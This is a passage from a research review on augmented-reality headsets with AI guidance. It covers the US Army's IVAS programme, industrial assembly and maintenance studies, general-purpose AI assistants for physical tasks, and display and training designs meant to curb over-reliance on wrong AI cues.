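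The soldiers also knew their own equipment far better than the headset, so more practice might have closed part of the gap. But practice would not have fixed most of their complaints, which included poor low-light images, bulk, unreliability, limited peripheral vision and difficulty telling friend from foe. Microsoft had already tried to improve the display before a trial in March 2022, but the improvement varied from one headset to another, and soldiers were no more satisfied with their ability to detect and recognise enemies.

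Two months before the June test, the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) warned that the Army might spend up to $21.88 billion on a headset that soldiers would not want to use. The Army surveyed soldiers after each trial and used the results to change the design, but it had never set a minimum level of acceptance. The surveys could therefore show whether a new version was better than the last, but not whether it was good enough. The Army replied that its regulations already covered the matter, and the auditors left their recommendations open. Programme officials told the auditors that soldiers would use the first version mainly at night, one of the conditions in which the 2019 prototype had been least useful.

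### Later versions and the successor

The Army made two more versions, but neither went through an operational test, which is a trial by ordinary units under realistic conditions.

| Version | Testing with soldiers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| HoloLens 2 prototype | Trial in late 2019 | Useful in daylight movement, weak at night and indoors |
| IVAS 1.0 | Operational demonstration in June 2022 | Worse than current equipment; going into storage |
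| IVAS 1.1 | No operational test | Going into storage |
| IVAS 1.2 | Internal trials; the Army cancelled the operational assessment | About 400 headsets inform the successor's design |

The internal trials of version 1.2 included one with two squads in August 2024. DOT&E notes that these trials were not meant to reproduce operational conditions. Doug Bush, who was in charge of Army acquisition, called soldiers' early reactions at Fort Drum "very positive", according to Shephard Media's *IVAS 1.2 receives 'very positive' feedback in initial trials, says US Army*.

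The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, was much less favourable. It found that version 1.2 did not adequately fix the poor low-light performance or the added weight on the helmet, according to Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles report reveals* (2026). Version 1.2 did not have an operational test, so we can't tell how it would have compared with existing night-vision goggles in the field.

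DOT&E reports that in April 2025 the Army let the defence company Anduril take over Microsoft's contract, cancelled an assessment of version 1.2 scheduled for that month, and ended testing and production of IVAS. By then the programme had cost an estimated $1.8 billion, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), and had delivered no headset that soldiers could use in operations.

The successor to IVAS, Soldier Borne Mission Command, is still at the prototype stage in late 2026. Anduril and the start-up Rivet each have a contract. Anduril's headset resembles IVAS, while Rivet is making lighter-looking military smart glasses. Rivet's chief executive says the company has delivered its first 70 prototypes (Terrill, 2026, *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*). Anduril's founder expected deliveries to grow to hundreds of units, probably in 2027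 (Defense Daily, *Army Taps Anduril, Rivet For IVAS Follow-On*).

Anduril will run continuous operational assessments with Army brigades, so soldiers may evaluate the new system earlier than they did IVAS. Members of the House Armed Services Committee want GAO to examine how the Army is buying it, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Wants Closer Look At Army's SBMC Program*. We know of no published operational test of either design.

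### AI target cues remain untested in the field

We know of no published field test in which soldiers received both correct and incorrect AI target cues in IVAS or its successor. The closest published result is the favourable reaction to person-of-interest identification in 2019, which doesn't measure how often the identifications were right. Anduril nonetheless advertises a single system that combines night vision, AR and AI, and Rivet's chief executive imagines soldiers commanding an AI agent that commands robots and drones.

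A shooting range where everything is a target is a poor place to test such cues, because the harm comes when a cue marks a civilian or a fellow soldier. How often that happens depends on who is in the scene as well as on the AI model. Suppose a model marks 95% of enemies and wrongly marks 5% of everyone else. If one person in ten is an enemy, the model marks 9.5 enemies and 4.5 others in every hundred people, so about a third of its marks are wrong. If one person in a hundred is an enemy, about five marks in six are wrong. Software that performs very well in an exercise full of opponents could therefore be dangerous in a village where most people are civilians.

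The Army's virtual training system would allow a safer test. In 2019, squads used it to clear a building containing virtual enemies, civilians and hostages, then received feedback on their shots. Researchers could add wrong cues to this exercise and count how often soldiers fired in response. The 2003 laboratory experiment with helmet and handheld displays would be a useful model.

### Time and errors in industry

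The evidence for industrial work is strongest in assembly and maintenance. Chinichian and Palm, who work for a Dublin company that has installed AR in industry, reviewed the research in 2026. Across several controlled studies and systematic reviews, workers were faster and made fewer errors with AR guidance than with instructions on paper or a screen. Chinichian and Palm consider the evidence on assembly time mature and the evidence on mental workload emerging. They describe the benefits for quality inspection as emerging but real.

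AR also helps in training. Pooled studies show an average gain of about 0.6 standard deviations over other training methods, with 0.73 for practical procedures and 0.62 for factual knowledge. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person trained with AR would outperform about 77% of those trained in other ways on procedures and about 73% on factual knowledge.

Another review found that AR improved speed and confidence more reliably than factual knowledge. That could be a problem for mechanics, since confidence without knowledge makes them more likely to accept a wrong instruction. Similarly, a pooled analysis of safety training found an overall benefit over conventional teaching but no reliable difference in what trainees knew afterwards.

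The projector's advantage over headsets in the button-pressing experiment also appears in assembly work. In direct comparisons, workers have sometimes assembled products faster, made fewer errors and had a lower mental workload with projected instructions than with either headsets or handheld devices, and they preferred the projected instructions.

A faster task may also add little to a company's output. Suppose three workstations on an assembly line need 50, 60 and 45 seconds for each product. If AR cuts the first station's time to 40 seconds, the line still finishes one product a minute, because the second station takes 60 seconds. Chinichian and Palm found that few studies measure the output of a whole line.

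Warehouse picking has a similar limit. If a picker spends 15 seconds walking to a shelf, 5 finding the item and 10 taking and scanning it, an arrow that cuts the finding time to 1 second saves 80% of the search time but only 13% of the total. A company that advertised the 80% figure would overstate the benefit to the warehouse.

### Do the gains last?

Chinichian and Palm found little data on whether productivity gains last or whether workers retain what they learn. The three-month comparison of glasses and phones at a Chinese airline, described earlier, is long for this field, but a technician might use the glasses for years.

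In the naval maintenance study, newcomers to a task gained most, which suggests that the gain shrinks as workers learn the task and returns when the task changes.

Suppose that guidance saves 60 seconds the first time a worker does a task, and that the saving halves with every ten repetitions. The savings would add up to about 15 minutes, however many times the worker repeated the task. A worker who started a new task every week would therefore save about 15 minutes a week, compared with 15 minutes a year for someone who did one task all year. A two-hour experiment with beginners would measure the largest savings but not the later decline.

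Quality-control workers at LEGO measure thousands of parts that look much alike, and they change jobs often. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Participatory AI* that no worker could learn to tell all these parts apart, so an aid that recognises them would stay useful even to experienced staff.

### Workers who refused the glasses

The LEGO project is also the clearest case of workers turning down a headset. The researchers visited the workplace, interviewed quality-control staff and held workshops with them before choosing a technology. Workers' main source of error was nearly symmetrical parts, which are easy to measure in the wrong orientation. The idea of using AI to show where to measure also came from these sessions.

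The designers then showed the workers AR glasses, projection and ordinary displays. The workers rejected the glasses and asked for an ordinary display, and further experiments led to a screen built into the tabletop. When a worker places a part on it, a recognition model identifies the part and its orientation from camera images, and arrows show where to measure. Workers needed to consult manuals and supervisors less often.

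The table also suited the software, because the model was much worse at recognising a part in someone's hand than one lying still. Elmqvist and colleagues say that glasses might become an option if this improves. A later version needed only a phone or tablet camera on a stand.

The arrows on the table can also be wrong. Nearly symmetrical parts were hard for both the model and the workers, so the researchers had to create extra training images of them. Workers are therefore poorly placed to notice the model's most likely errors. The project did not include a long-term evaluation, so we don't know how workers responded to wrong arrows after months of use.

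The LEGO workers could refuse before the company had bought anything, whereas soldiers judged IVAS 1.0 after the Army had approval to buy up to 10,000 headsets. Elmqvist and colleagues still call the workers' influence shallow, because the researchers alone chose the AI methods and had trouble getting time with staff.

Other studies of acceptance rely on workers' own reports. Chinichian and Palm cite findings that workers adopt AR more readily, and report larger gains, when they see a clear use for it. Such reports are weaker evidence than measured performance, because people who already like a device may overestimate how much it helps them. Chinichian and Palm add that poor software and poor integration with a company's other systems hold back adoption more than the headsets do, and that eye tracking raises concerns about surveillance because it can reveal what a worker is doing.

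### Sickness, neck load and awareness

A headset can speed up work and still harm the wearer. Most soldiers in the June 2022 test reported at least one symptom from a list that included disorientation, dizziness, eye strain, headaches, nausea, neck strain and tunnel vision. An earlier Congressional Research Service note refers to reports of "mission-affecting physical impairments" and compares the symptoms with those of some commercial headset users.

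If each of those seven complaints affected only 10% of soldiers, independently of the others, 52% would still report "at least one symptom". Symptoms tend to occur together, so the individual rates were probably higher than 10%. But DOT&E does not separate mild eye strain from severe nausea, or say how often soldiers had symptoms with their existing night-vision goggles, which also put weight on the head.

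Cybersickness is the nausea, dizziness and discomfort that displays can cause. Chinichian and Palm report that its severity depends strongly on the type of display and on what it shows. It is worse with video pass-through than with a direct view or an optical see-through headset, because camera images distort depth and scale. It is also worse on a moving vehicle. Better software reduces cybersickness but does not eliminate it.

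IVAS had a see-through display, but at night soldiers relied on pictures from its cameras, much as people do with video pass-through. In 2019 the thermal picture lagged behind soldiers' movements, which made it hard to move. This kind of lag affects more than a late cue does, because it misplaces the ground the soldier is about to step on and not just a single mark.

The turning force a headset puts on the neck is its weight multiplied by its horizontal distance from the point where the head pivots. A 500-gram display held 10 centimetres in front of that point adds about 0.5 newton-metres, while the 95-gram Aura glasses would add less than 0.1 at the same distance. Looking down at a workbench moves the weight farther forward and increases the turning force. IVAS kept its computer and batteries on the body, but soldiers still complained of neck strain.

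Chinichian and Palm conclude that headset weight, poor optical fit and holding the head in one position contribute to muscle and joint strain, but they found little research on the effects of daily use. The airline experiment tested how much the glasses help tired technicians, so it does not show whether wearing them for a shift is tiring.

The limited peripheral vision that soldiers complained of could contribute to trips and collisions with vehicles, since people often first notice a forklift truck from the corner of an eye. Attentional tunnelling can add to the danger. Chinichian and Palm say that industrial workers systematically miss hazards that the display does not mark, especially when overlays sit in the centre of the view and the task is demanding.

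Version 1.2 of IVAS reduced the display's field of view from 70 to 60 degrees. The change may let soldiers see more of their surroundings if the housing is smaller too.

Trials like these are far too small to show whether headsets change the number of accidents. Suppose that one worker in a hundred has a trip injury each year and that a headset doubles the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 workers with headsets and 2,300 without for a year. Among 34 workers, the number in the naval study, they would expect one injury every three years without headsets and two with them. A company that saw no injuries in a three-month pilot would learn almost nothing about that risk.

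## What changes when a general-purpose AI model decides what to show?

A headset assistant built on a general-purpose AI model can tell the wearer what to do next as well as where to look. In a small trial, beginners finished unfamiliar tasks far more often with an AI assistant than with paper instructions. But assistants tested in 2026 were poor at judging from a camera when someone needed help. We also know of no headset study that has measured how often people follow such an assistant when its advice is wrong.

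### From marking a valve to advising a mechanic

The recognition model in the mechanic's headset only finds the object that best matches a stored picture. An assistant built on a vision-language model, which can also respond in words, has to use the camera video, the mechanic's speech and a repair manual to work out which procedure applies, which step the mechanic has reached and whether the last step succeeded. It must then choose and word its advice, and either give it now or stay silent.

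A mistake at any point can spoil the result. If the software got the procedure, the step, the state of the work, the advice and the timing each right 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only 77% of the time.

An assistant can also make more kinds of errors. A wrong arrow usually marks an object that the mechanic can inspect. But an assistant can invent a step that no manual contains, or give the tightening torque for a similar pump, and the mechanic would see nothing on the bench to indicate that the torque is wrong.

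Correct advice can also become wrong by the time it arrives, especially if the model runs on a remote computer. Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, warn that accurate components don't guarantee useful advice, because the evidence behind it can become outdated. An instruction to close a valve before loosening a pipe is useless, and perhaps alarming, if it arrives after the pipe is loose.

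### Losing track of the task

*RegulAR* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared two assistants on a Meta Quest 3, a video pass-through headset. Twelve people from a university scrambled eggs in a microwave with one assistant and made a scented candle with the other, in a balanced order. To provoke mistakes, the researchers left out some materials and supplied misleading ones, such as cocoa powder instead of pepper.

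Both assistants used the same models, written instructions and camera images. Unlike the plain assistant, the other also kept a task graph, a record of how the steps depended on each other and which ones the wearer had finished.

The plain assistant identified the current action correctly 69% of the time, compared with 90% for the assistant with the graph. It registered 46% of the actions that people completed, while the assistant with the graph registered 90%. One participant kept getting suggestions to add milk that was already in the mug, and ended up with over-diluted eggs.

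The plain assistant also caught about 12 of 18 skipped steps but raised 45 false alarms. Roughly four in five of these warnings were wrong, compared with about one in four with the graph.

Even with the graph, some advice still came late. Six of the 12 participants noticed a delay in recognition, and some warnings came after the relevant moment had passed. The software checked the camera images only every five seconds, so a mistake could be several seconds old before the model began to process it.

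With the graph, participants understood the task better and felt more confident. Their ratings of mental demand, time pressure, effort and disruption did not differ reliably, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate difference. Everyone had an assistant in both tasks, so the ratings don't show whether an assistant adds to the workload of following a printed recipe. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which tracked the task, was small and already old when the study appeared, and newer models would probably make fewer tracking errors.

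### Do people do the task better?

Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, tested an assistant on a HoloLens 2. Twelve university students made tea, pinwheel sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and applied a tourniquet. They did each task three times, in varying orders: once with only its name and goal, once with paper instructions and once with the assistant. The table gives the results for first attempts.

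| Help | Attempts that succeeded | Steps with errors | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task name and goal only | 20% | 39% | 106 seconds |
| Paper instructions | 29% | 18% | 144 seconds |
| AI assistant | 70% | 16% | 187 seconds |

Paper instructions are the fairer comparison, because people without instructions had to guess the recipe. The share of faulty steps was only slightly lower with the assistant than with paper, but more than twice as many attempts succeeded. The assistant may have prevented the mistakes that ruin a task. The percentages are rough, though, because 12 people doing four tasks make only 48 first attempts, about 16 for each condition.

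The assistant also made people about 30% slower than they were with paper. The delay hardly matters when making a sandwich, but a tourniquet has to stop severe bleeding quickly. Participants rated the relevance of the assistant's answers 2.67 out of 5, their lowest rating.

This assistant had little opportunity to invent a step because its instructions came from a prepared library. A language model interpreted what people said and put the stored steps into natural language, while separate vision models tracked progress. The trial tested the delivery of human-written steps, so it can't show how often a model that writes its own instructions would mislead the wearer.

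### Reliance and confident wording

The diluted eggs show that a wearer can follow a general-purpose assistant's wrong advice, but neither a single case nor a questionnaire can show how often this happens. *Generative Tutorial* (2026), a study of AI-generated visual instructions for physical tasks, includes survey questions on whether people relied on the guidance and whether they noticed any that seemed incorrect or outdated. Answers to the second question leave out every error that people missed. To measure reliance, researchers would have to plant wrong steps and count how many people carry them out, as they have done with wrong arrows.

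A sentence can express doubt, while an arrow looks the same however uncertain the model's output is. The only evidence we know of on how confident wording affects people comes from ordinary screens. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and their own answers were more often correct. Some still accepted wrong answers.

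This may not carry over to a headset. Someone at a desk can reread an answer and look for another source, while a mechanic with both hands on a pipe hears a sentence once or glances at a short line of text. Small displays also give designers a reason to cut words. NYU VIDA Lab's *PTG* lists ARTiST, a tool that automatically shortens and simplifies instructions for AR. Shortening "this is probably the left valve" to "left valve" would remove the warning that the AI is unsure.

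### Knowing when to speak

An assistant that speaks without being asked has to judge whether a user has only paused or needs help. In *FLUID*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied how human instructors do this, using first-person videos of people doing tasks while a remote instructor watched and talked to them. They analysed 43 sessions from a collection in which people had the recipe beforehand and 72 from one in which people depended on the instructor.

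When people had the recipe, their instructors made a necessary remark after 13% of completed steps, made an optional one, such as "nice", after 17.5%, and said nothing after 70%. When people depended on the instructor, instructors made a necessary remark after 66% of completed steps. So an assistant that announces the next step after every completed one would suit a novice but annoy someone who already knows the procedure.

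Zhao and colleagues also scored the timing of advice. For an unprompted remark they marked three times: *t*₀, when the first sign of a need appeared, *t*₁, when the need was clear, and *t*₂, when the remark stopped being useful. A correct remark at time *t* scores

*s* = 1 − 0.7[(*t*₁ − *t*)/(*t*₁ − *t*₀)]² before *t*₁

*s* = √cos[π(*t* − *t*₁)/2(*t*₂ − *t*₁)] from *t*₁ to *t*₂

and nothing outside those times. Suppose a mechanic drifts towards the wrong valve at 0 seconds, clearly reaches for it at 4 and has fitted it by 10. A warning scores 0.3 at 0 seconds, 1 at 4 seconds and about 0.5 at 9 seconds. The researchers set the shape of this curve to match three people's ratings of when a remark would be appropriate.

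They then ran live assistants on the videos, including Gemini 3.8 Live, which Google released in September 2026, and gave each the same description of the task. In the sessions where people had the recipe, Gemini averaged 0.06 for necessary unprompted remarks, compared with 0.92 for the human instructors. It averaged 0.13 when responding to something the person had said. About one in seven of its remarks was both appropriate and well timed, compared with more than four in five of the instructors'.

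The human instructors' scores are partly a product of the scoring method, because the researchers used those instructors' own remarks to decide which remarks were necessary and when. An assistant got no credit for a useful remark that the instructor had not made. But the test also made the task easier for the assistants by giving them the real conversation up to each point, so their own earlier mistakes could not mislead them. The gap is probably smaller than the scores suggest, but it is too wide for the scoring method to explain all of it.

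Timing was much of the difficulty. When the researchers prompted Gemini at the moments when it should have spoken, its score for unprompted guidance rose from 0.06 to 0.26. When they also told it what had just happened, such as a particular mistake, the score reached 0.35. Even with that help, its advice was often wrong or too late.

Making an assistant quieter also made it miss more necessary remarks. Zhao and colleagues built an assistant that checked for specific evidence before speaking and made 1.3 unprompted remarks a minute. When they let its model decide directly whether to speak, it made nearly 15 a minute, and over 60% of them repeated earlier ones. It also talked over the user for three quarters of the time the user was speaking. But it scored higher for necessary remarks, at 0.12 compared with 0.05 for the selective version.

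These results concern spoken advice on recorded video. Nobody wore a headset or could ignore the assistant, argue with it or act on a mistake. A written message would not interrupt a conversation, but it would add visual clutter.

### The US defence programme

Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance (PTG), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), was an ambitious attempt to build headset assistants for skilled work. In its call for proposals, DARPA asked for assistants that would help mechanics, medics and other specialists with tasks within and beyond their skills. According to DARPA's *PTG*, the assistants would learn a task from checklists, illustrated manuals and training videos, then watch the wearer and correct errors.

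The teams started with cooking. DARPA's *A New Generation of AI Assistants* (2023) reported that prototypes had helped people complete recipes. In an independent evaluation, MIT Lincoln Laboratory spent four weeks testing the prototypes on pinwheel sandwiches, pour-over coffee and a mug cake. The evaluators made deliberate mistakes and used difficult lighting in harder tests. Marianne DeAngelus, a senior staff member at the laboratory, said that "results were mixed" on recognising errors. No system was best overall, and no error was caught by every system.

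The next round covered tourniquets, small engines and the checks before a Black Hawk helicopter flight. *Using Mixed Reality and Artificial Intelligence for Complex Task Guidance* (Williamson, Powell and colleagues, 2025) describes a helicopter assistant from a group that included Northrop Grumman, one of the PTG companies. Pilots and novices wore a Magic Leap 2 in a simulated cockpit and worked through a 250-step preflight procedure, then emergencies in flight. Planning software tracked their progress and chose the guidance, and a language model only turned it into speech. Williamson and colleagues report that novices could complete the procedures as if an expert were guiding them, but say their first studies were too limited to fully test whether people learned the skills.

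New York University's system also did not use a general-purpose model to choose steps. *Design and Implementation of the Transparent, Interpretable, and Multimodal (TIM) AR Personal Assistant* (McGowan, Rulff and colleagues, 2025) describes specialised vision models that recognise objects and actions, and a graph or a small statistical model that infers the current step. These designs limit invented steps, but people have to prepare each procedure in advance. PTG's results therefore provide little evidence about how well a 2026 general-purpose model would do the whole job. We know of no published final evaluation of the programme, and no evidence that any of its assistants has entered service.

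### Testing two tasks at once

Most of these studies measure how well people do the task the assistant helps with. Janaka, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Cannot Optimize What You Cannot Measure* that this is the wrong test for assistants that people use while walking or working. Such an assistant changes what it shows as the situation changes, so its designers can't check every case in advance. One session in a quiet corridor, for example, shows little about how the assistant behaves when the corridor fills with people.

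A review of research on see-through headsets and multitasking found that most studies use fixed conditions and a single session, and seldom measure how much one task interferes with another. Its clearest example is GlassMessaging, a system for sending messages from a headset. It made messaging 40% faster, but accuracy on the physical task people were doing at the same time fell from 99.1% to 96.6%. That is nearly four times as many errors, which a test of messaging alone would miss.

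They also criticise the standard workload questionnaire, which gives one score for everything a person is doing. If someone reports a high workload after walking and sorting messages, researchers can't tell from the score which task caused it. An assistant that held back messages whenever the score was high would sometimes hold them back for the wrong reason.

Janaka and colleagues propose that each test should combine a physical task, a digital task and a planned disruption. In their assembly scenario, people build a kit while consulting instructions, and an interruption makes them stop mid-step and then resume. The researchers record assembly errors, the time spent getting instructions and the time taken to resume.

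They would then plot performance on one task against performance on the other for several versions of the display. The best combinations form a boundary, called a performance operating characteristic. A version that speeds up the instructions by causing assembly errors moves along this boundary, while a better design moves the boundary outwards. An assistant's score, called average regret, is its mean distance from the boundary across *N* situations:

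*R* = (1/*N*) Σ *dᵢ*

In their made-up example, an assistant that schedules messages is 0.04 from the boundary in an empty corridor and 0.14 from it in a crowded one, an average of 0.09. Most of the loss comes from the 40 seconds the software takes to detect the crowd.

An average is a poor safety measure, though. An assistant that is perfect in nine situations and 0.9 from the boundary in the tenth also scores 0.09, even if a forklift truck appears in the tenth. Dangerous situations would need a separate limit on the worst result.

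For assistants whose users need to judge how far to trust them, the proposal calls for at least three sessions with deliberate errors, to see whether trust recovers. Its surgery scenario would also record how often people act on a wrong or outdated overlay without checking it, a measure of reliance that the headset studies lack. Three sessions could show how people react to a first error, but they could hardly show how months of mostly good advice affect people's willingness to check.

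The paper's title overstates the case. Designers can stop an assistant from asking for milk twice without testing multitasking, but they can't tell from how well the eggs turn out whether the wearer would have noticed a pan catching fire. The people who followed the moving green ring did their task as well as before but noticed less around them.

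## Which designs and training reduce the errors?

The remedies with the best headset evidence make it easier for wearers to check whether a cue is right. They keep a picture of the target in view, put the advice on a map that also shows the facts behind it, or give the wearer a fixed routine for checking. Confidence displays and softer highlights did not make soldiers more accurate in simulated headsets. Researchers have tested requiring people to check advice mainly on ordinary screens, where it can lead them to reject good advice as well as bad. We know of no experiment that trained headset wearers on a system's failures, or that hid an overlay when a hazard came near.

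### Showing the system's confidence

A confidence display is meant to show the wearer when to search more carefully, which an ordinary arrow can't do. This helps only if the wearer does better than the system when the system's confidence is low.

Suppose an aid has high confidence in four cases out of five and is right in 95% of those, but in only 70% of the rest, so it is right 90% of the time overall. If a mechanic follows it when its confidence is high and otherwise decides alone, their accuracy is 0.76 + 0.2*u*, where *u* is the mechanic's own accuracy on the doubtful cases. If *u* is 90%, the total is 94%. If *u* is 65%, the unaided rate in the toy-block experiment, the total is 89%, slightly worse than always obeying the aid. Parts that confuse a model often confuse people too, as the LEGO project showed. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a screen-based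 experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often, but their decisions were no better because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

US Army researchers tested a confidence display in a virtual-reality headset that simulated AR. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) had 36 soldiers judge whether an approaching figure was a friend or an enemy from its camouflage. In some trials, the camouflage blended the friendly and enemy patterns. A box always surrounded the figure. In two conditions, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box also showed the system's threat estimate (an estimate of 80% filled eight dots, for example). The estimate became more accurate as the figure came closer.

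In data from 29 soldiers, the researchers found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate. The table shows how often the soldiers were wrong when the figure's uniform was entirely friendly or entirely enemy.

| Display | Near figure, called enemy | Near figure, called friendly | Far figure, called enemy | Far figure, called friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | 10% | 34% | 18% | 38% |
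| Box and bar | 10% | 27% | 39% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 5% | 28% | 33% | 37% |

Soldiers who had only the box were more careful about calling a figure an enemy than a friend. For figures that started 75 metres away, this caution disappeared when soldiers had the bar or the dots. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when they could not see the target well. But the estimate was least accurate then, and a wrong "enemy" call could mean shooting a comrade.

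The size of the change is uncertain. The interval for the dots runs from 20% to 47%. The interval printed for the bar, 1% to 22%, must be a mistake because it excludes the bar's estimate of 39%. A programming error also spoiled the response times for far figures, so the experiment can't show how much the displays slowed responses.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested confidence information on an ordinary screen. In 200 simulated missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles with advice that was right 75% of the time. About half of them also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, which made no overall difference. When confidence was lower, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice, and they took longer. The paper also describes an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots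 who saw the aid's changing confidence showed less automation bias, but they commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

Showing how the aid reached its advice worked better. Students decided faster and more accurately when they could see which environmental factors the aid had used and how these affected each plan. Some earlier studies found that such explanations also made people more inclined to agree with the aid. In a headset, the explanation would also add clutter.

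### Coarser and less commanding cues

A cue that marks a region leaves wearers to choose the object, so they cannot follow it blindly. Under the serial search model with the toy-block estimates, finding the right valve in a circle that also holds five others takes 4.6 + 0.33 × 5/2, or about 5.4 seconds. An unaided search of fifty valves takes 12.7 seconds, so the circle saves about 7 seconds, most of what an arrow to the exact valve could save. The circle also protects against a model that picks the neighbouring valve, but not against one that picks a valve at the wrong end of the bench.

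Yeh and colleagues' experiments with helmet displays support the idea. A less precise cue reduced detection only slightly and left people's attention more widely spread when the system failed.

Making a precise cue look gentler has worked less well. The Army group's earlier experiment, *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), compared a yellow box, a soft yellow glow and no highlight. Forty-one soldiers did the same kind of friend-or-enemy task in virtual reality while watching nearby windows for a civilian. The system wrongly highlighted about a third of the civilians in the street, and the researchers had told the soldiers that this could happen.

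The type of highlight made no clear difference to errors. Soldiers found the glow more frustrating than no highlight (45 against 36 on the workload questionnaire), and several said it hurt their eyes, perhaps because its grainy edge seemed to flicker. They also noticed only 81% of the civilians who appeared while they were looking at the approaching figure, compared with 90% of those whose appearance did not depend on their gaze. So the glow may have worsened the tunnelling it was meant to reduce. However, soldiers made their decisions when the figure was about two metres farther away with the glow than with the box.

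This experiment was a weak test of either highlight. The figure could appear in only four places, so soldiers hardly needed help to find it. A civilian appeared in 80% of trials, so soldiers also had good reason to keep watching the windows. Time pressure may matter more than the style of the cue. Soldiers misjudged 6.6% of the clearest uniforms in this experiment and 27% in the 2024 one, which added points and other game elements to make them decide faster.

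The flat minimap in the coffee-machine experiment by Liu and colleagues is the clearest success for a less commanding display. Of the three poor suggestions in each block of trials, participants accepted an average of 0.72 (about a quarter) with the minimap and 1.41 (about half) with the life-size X-ray view. They also wrongly rejected fewer good suggestions with the minimap, so it did not simply make them more sceptical, and they answered about a second faster.

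Participants did worse with the minimap when they then had to point to the machine they had chosen. The median error rate was 8% with the minimap and zero with the X-ray view, so a worker using a minimap could choose the right machine and then walk the wrong way.

With the minimap, 22 of the 32 participants said they usually made their own choice first and then compared it with the AI's, whereas many started from the AI's suggestion when using the X-ray view. The minimap made the queues and distances easier to judge, which probably mattered more than its plainer appearance.

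### Keeping the target in view

In the toy-block experiment, wrong cues reduced accuracy much less when people saw an icon (a picture of the target that stayed in view) than when they saw an arrow, but searches with the icon took about 15 seconds longer. Showing the picture beside the arrow might keep the arrow's speed and make the final comparison with the target easier. We know of no experiment that has tested this.

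In *PeriphAR*, Ren, Reddy and Nebeling (2026) tested a system for glasses with a small display at the edge of one eye's view, using a larger headset to simulate the glasses. When the wearer looks at an object, the display shows a simplified image of whatever the software has identified as their selection, so they can confirm or reject it without looking away. People noticed colour in this image better than shape, but much less so when the contrast was low. They preferred a version that adjusted the colour to stand out from the most similarly coloured object nearby.

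Colour would not help a mechanic facing fifty valves of the same green. The image also shows what the system has selected, which may not be what the job needs. If the AI recommended the wrong valve and the mechanic looked at it, the image would accurately show the wrong valve. The mechanic would also have to see the ordered part to catch the mistake.

### Requiring a check before acceptance

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that make people think before they accept advice, such as committing to their own answer first or waiting before the advice appears. The idea comes from checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in aviation and medicine.

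The main evidence comes from ordinary screens rather than headsets. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but mostly for people who enjoy effortful thinking. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), forcing functions also reduced reliance on correct advice, so overall performance was not reliably better than without AI. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people used AI recommendations to judge psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce bias. The most effective designs also tend to be the ones people find most cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). A milder version, in which the AI asks questions, looks more promising. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), it made people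 more likely to follow the AI when it was right and less likely when it was wrong.

A simple formula shows why a check can do harm. Let *r* be the cue's reliability, *g* the accuracy gained on wrong-cue trials and *l* the accuracy lost on right-cue trials because people reject good advice. The overall change is

Δ = (1 − *r*)*g* − *rl*

Suppose a check raises accuracy by 20 percentage points when the cue is wrong and lowers it by three when the cue is right. If the cue is right 83% of the time, the check raises overall accuracy by about 0.9 points. If the cue is right 98% of the time, the check lowers it by about 2.5 points, because there are few wrong cues to catch. The check is still worthwhile at 98% if following a wrong cue does ten times as much harm as any other error. But it takes time on every search. A three-second check would use up more than half of the five seconds that an arrow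 saved in the toy-block room.

The closest test on headsets added questions to instructions. In *From Following to Understanding* (Zhang, Yan and Suzuki, 2025), 16 people wearing an Apple Vision Pro made coffee and assembled an electronic circuit. They did one task with plain instructions and the other with short questions under some steps, such as how the step would affect the result. With the questions, they scored 0.66 standard deviations higher in a quiz about the task and opened 54% of the available explanations instead of 32%. Most said the questions were not a burden.

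It is less clear whether the questions reduced mistakes. The reported success rate was 94.8% with the questions and 68.8% without, but with 16 attempts in each condition the first figure can't be exact (15 out of 16 is 93.8%), and the difference could be chance (p = 0.126). The researchers did not measure time because participants were talking through their actions. All the instructions were correct, so the experiment didn't test whether the questions would help people catch a wrong one. Several participants said they trusted the instructions completely, and two doubted them only after failing the task.

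Furuya and colleagues' experiment with late tags gives better evidence that a check can prevent errors on a headset. Looking for the armband beneath each tag prevented most errors. The routine specified exactly what evidence to look at, and the armband was easy to see. A check is likely to help much less when people have only a fading memory of a part number to check against.

Software could also prompt users to check its advice only when they seem too trusting. In the screen-based study *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people accepted wrong advice most often when they rated their trust at 9 or 10, and rejected good advice more often when their trust was low. A headset would have to estimate users' trust without repeatedly asking them about it.

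### Hiding or fading overlays

An overlay that disappears at the right moment can't hide a hazard or compete with it for attention. People rarely switch overlays off at the right time themselves. In the large-area search study, many participants left even plainly inaccurate aids on.

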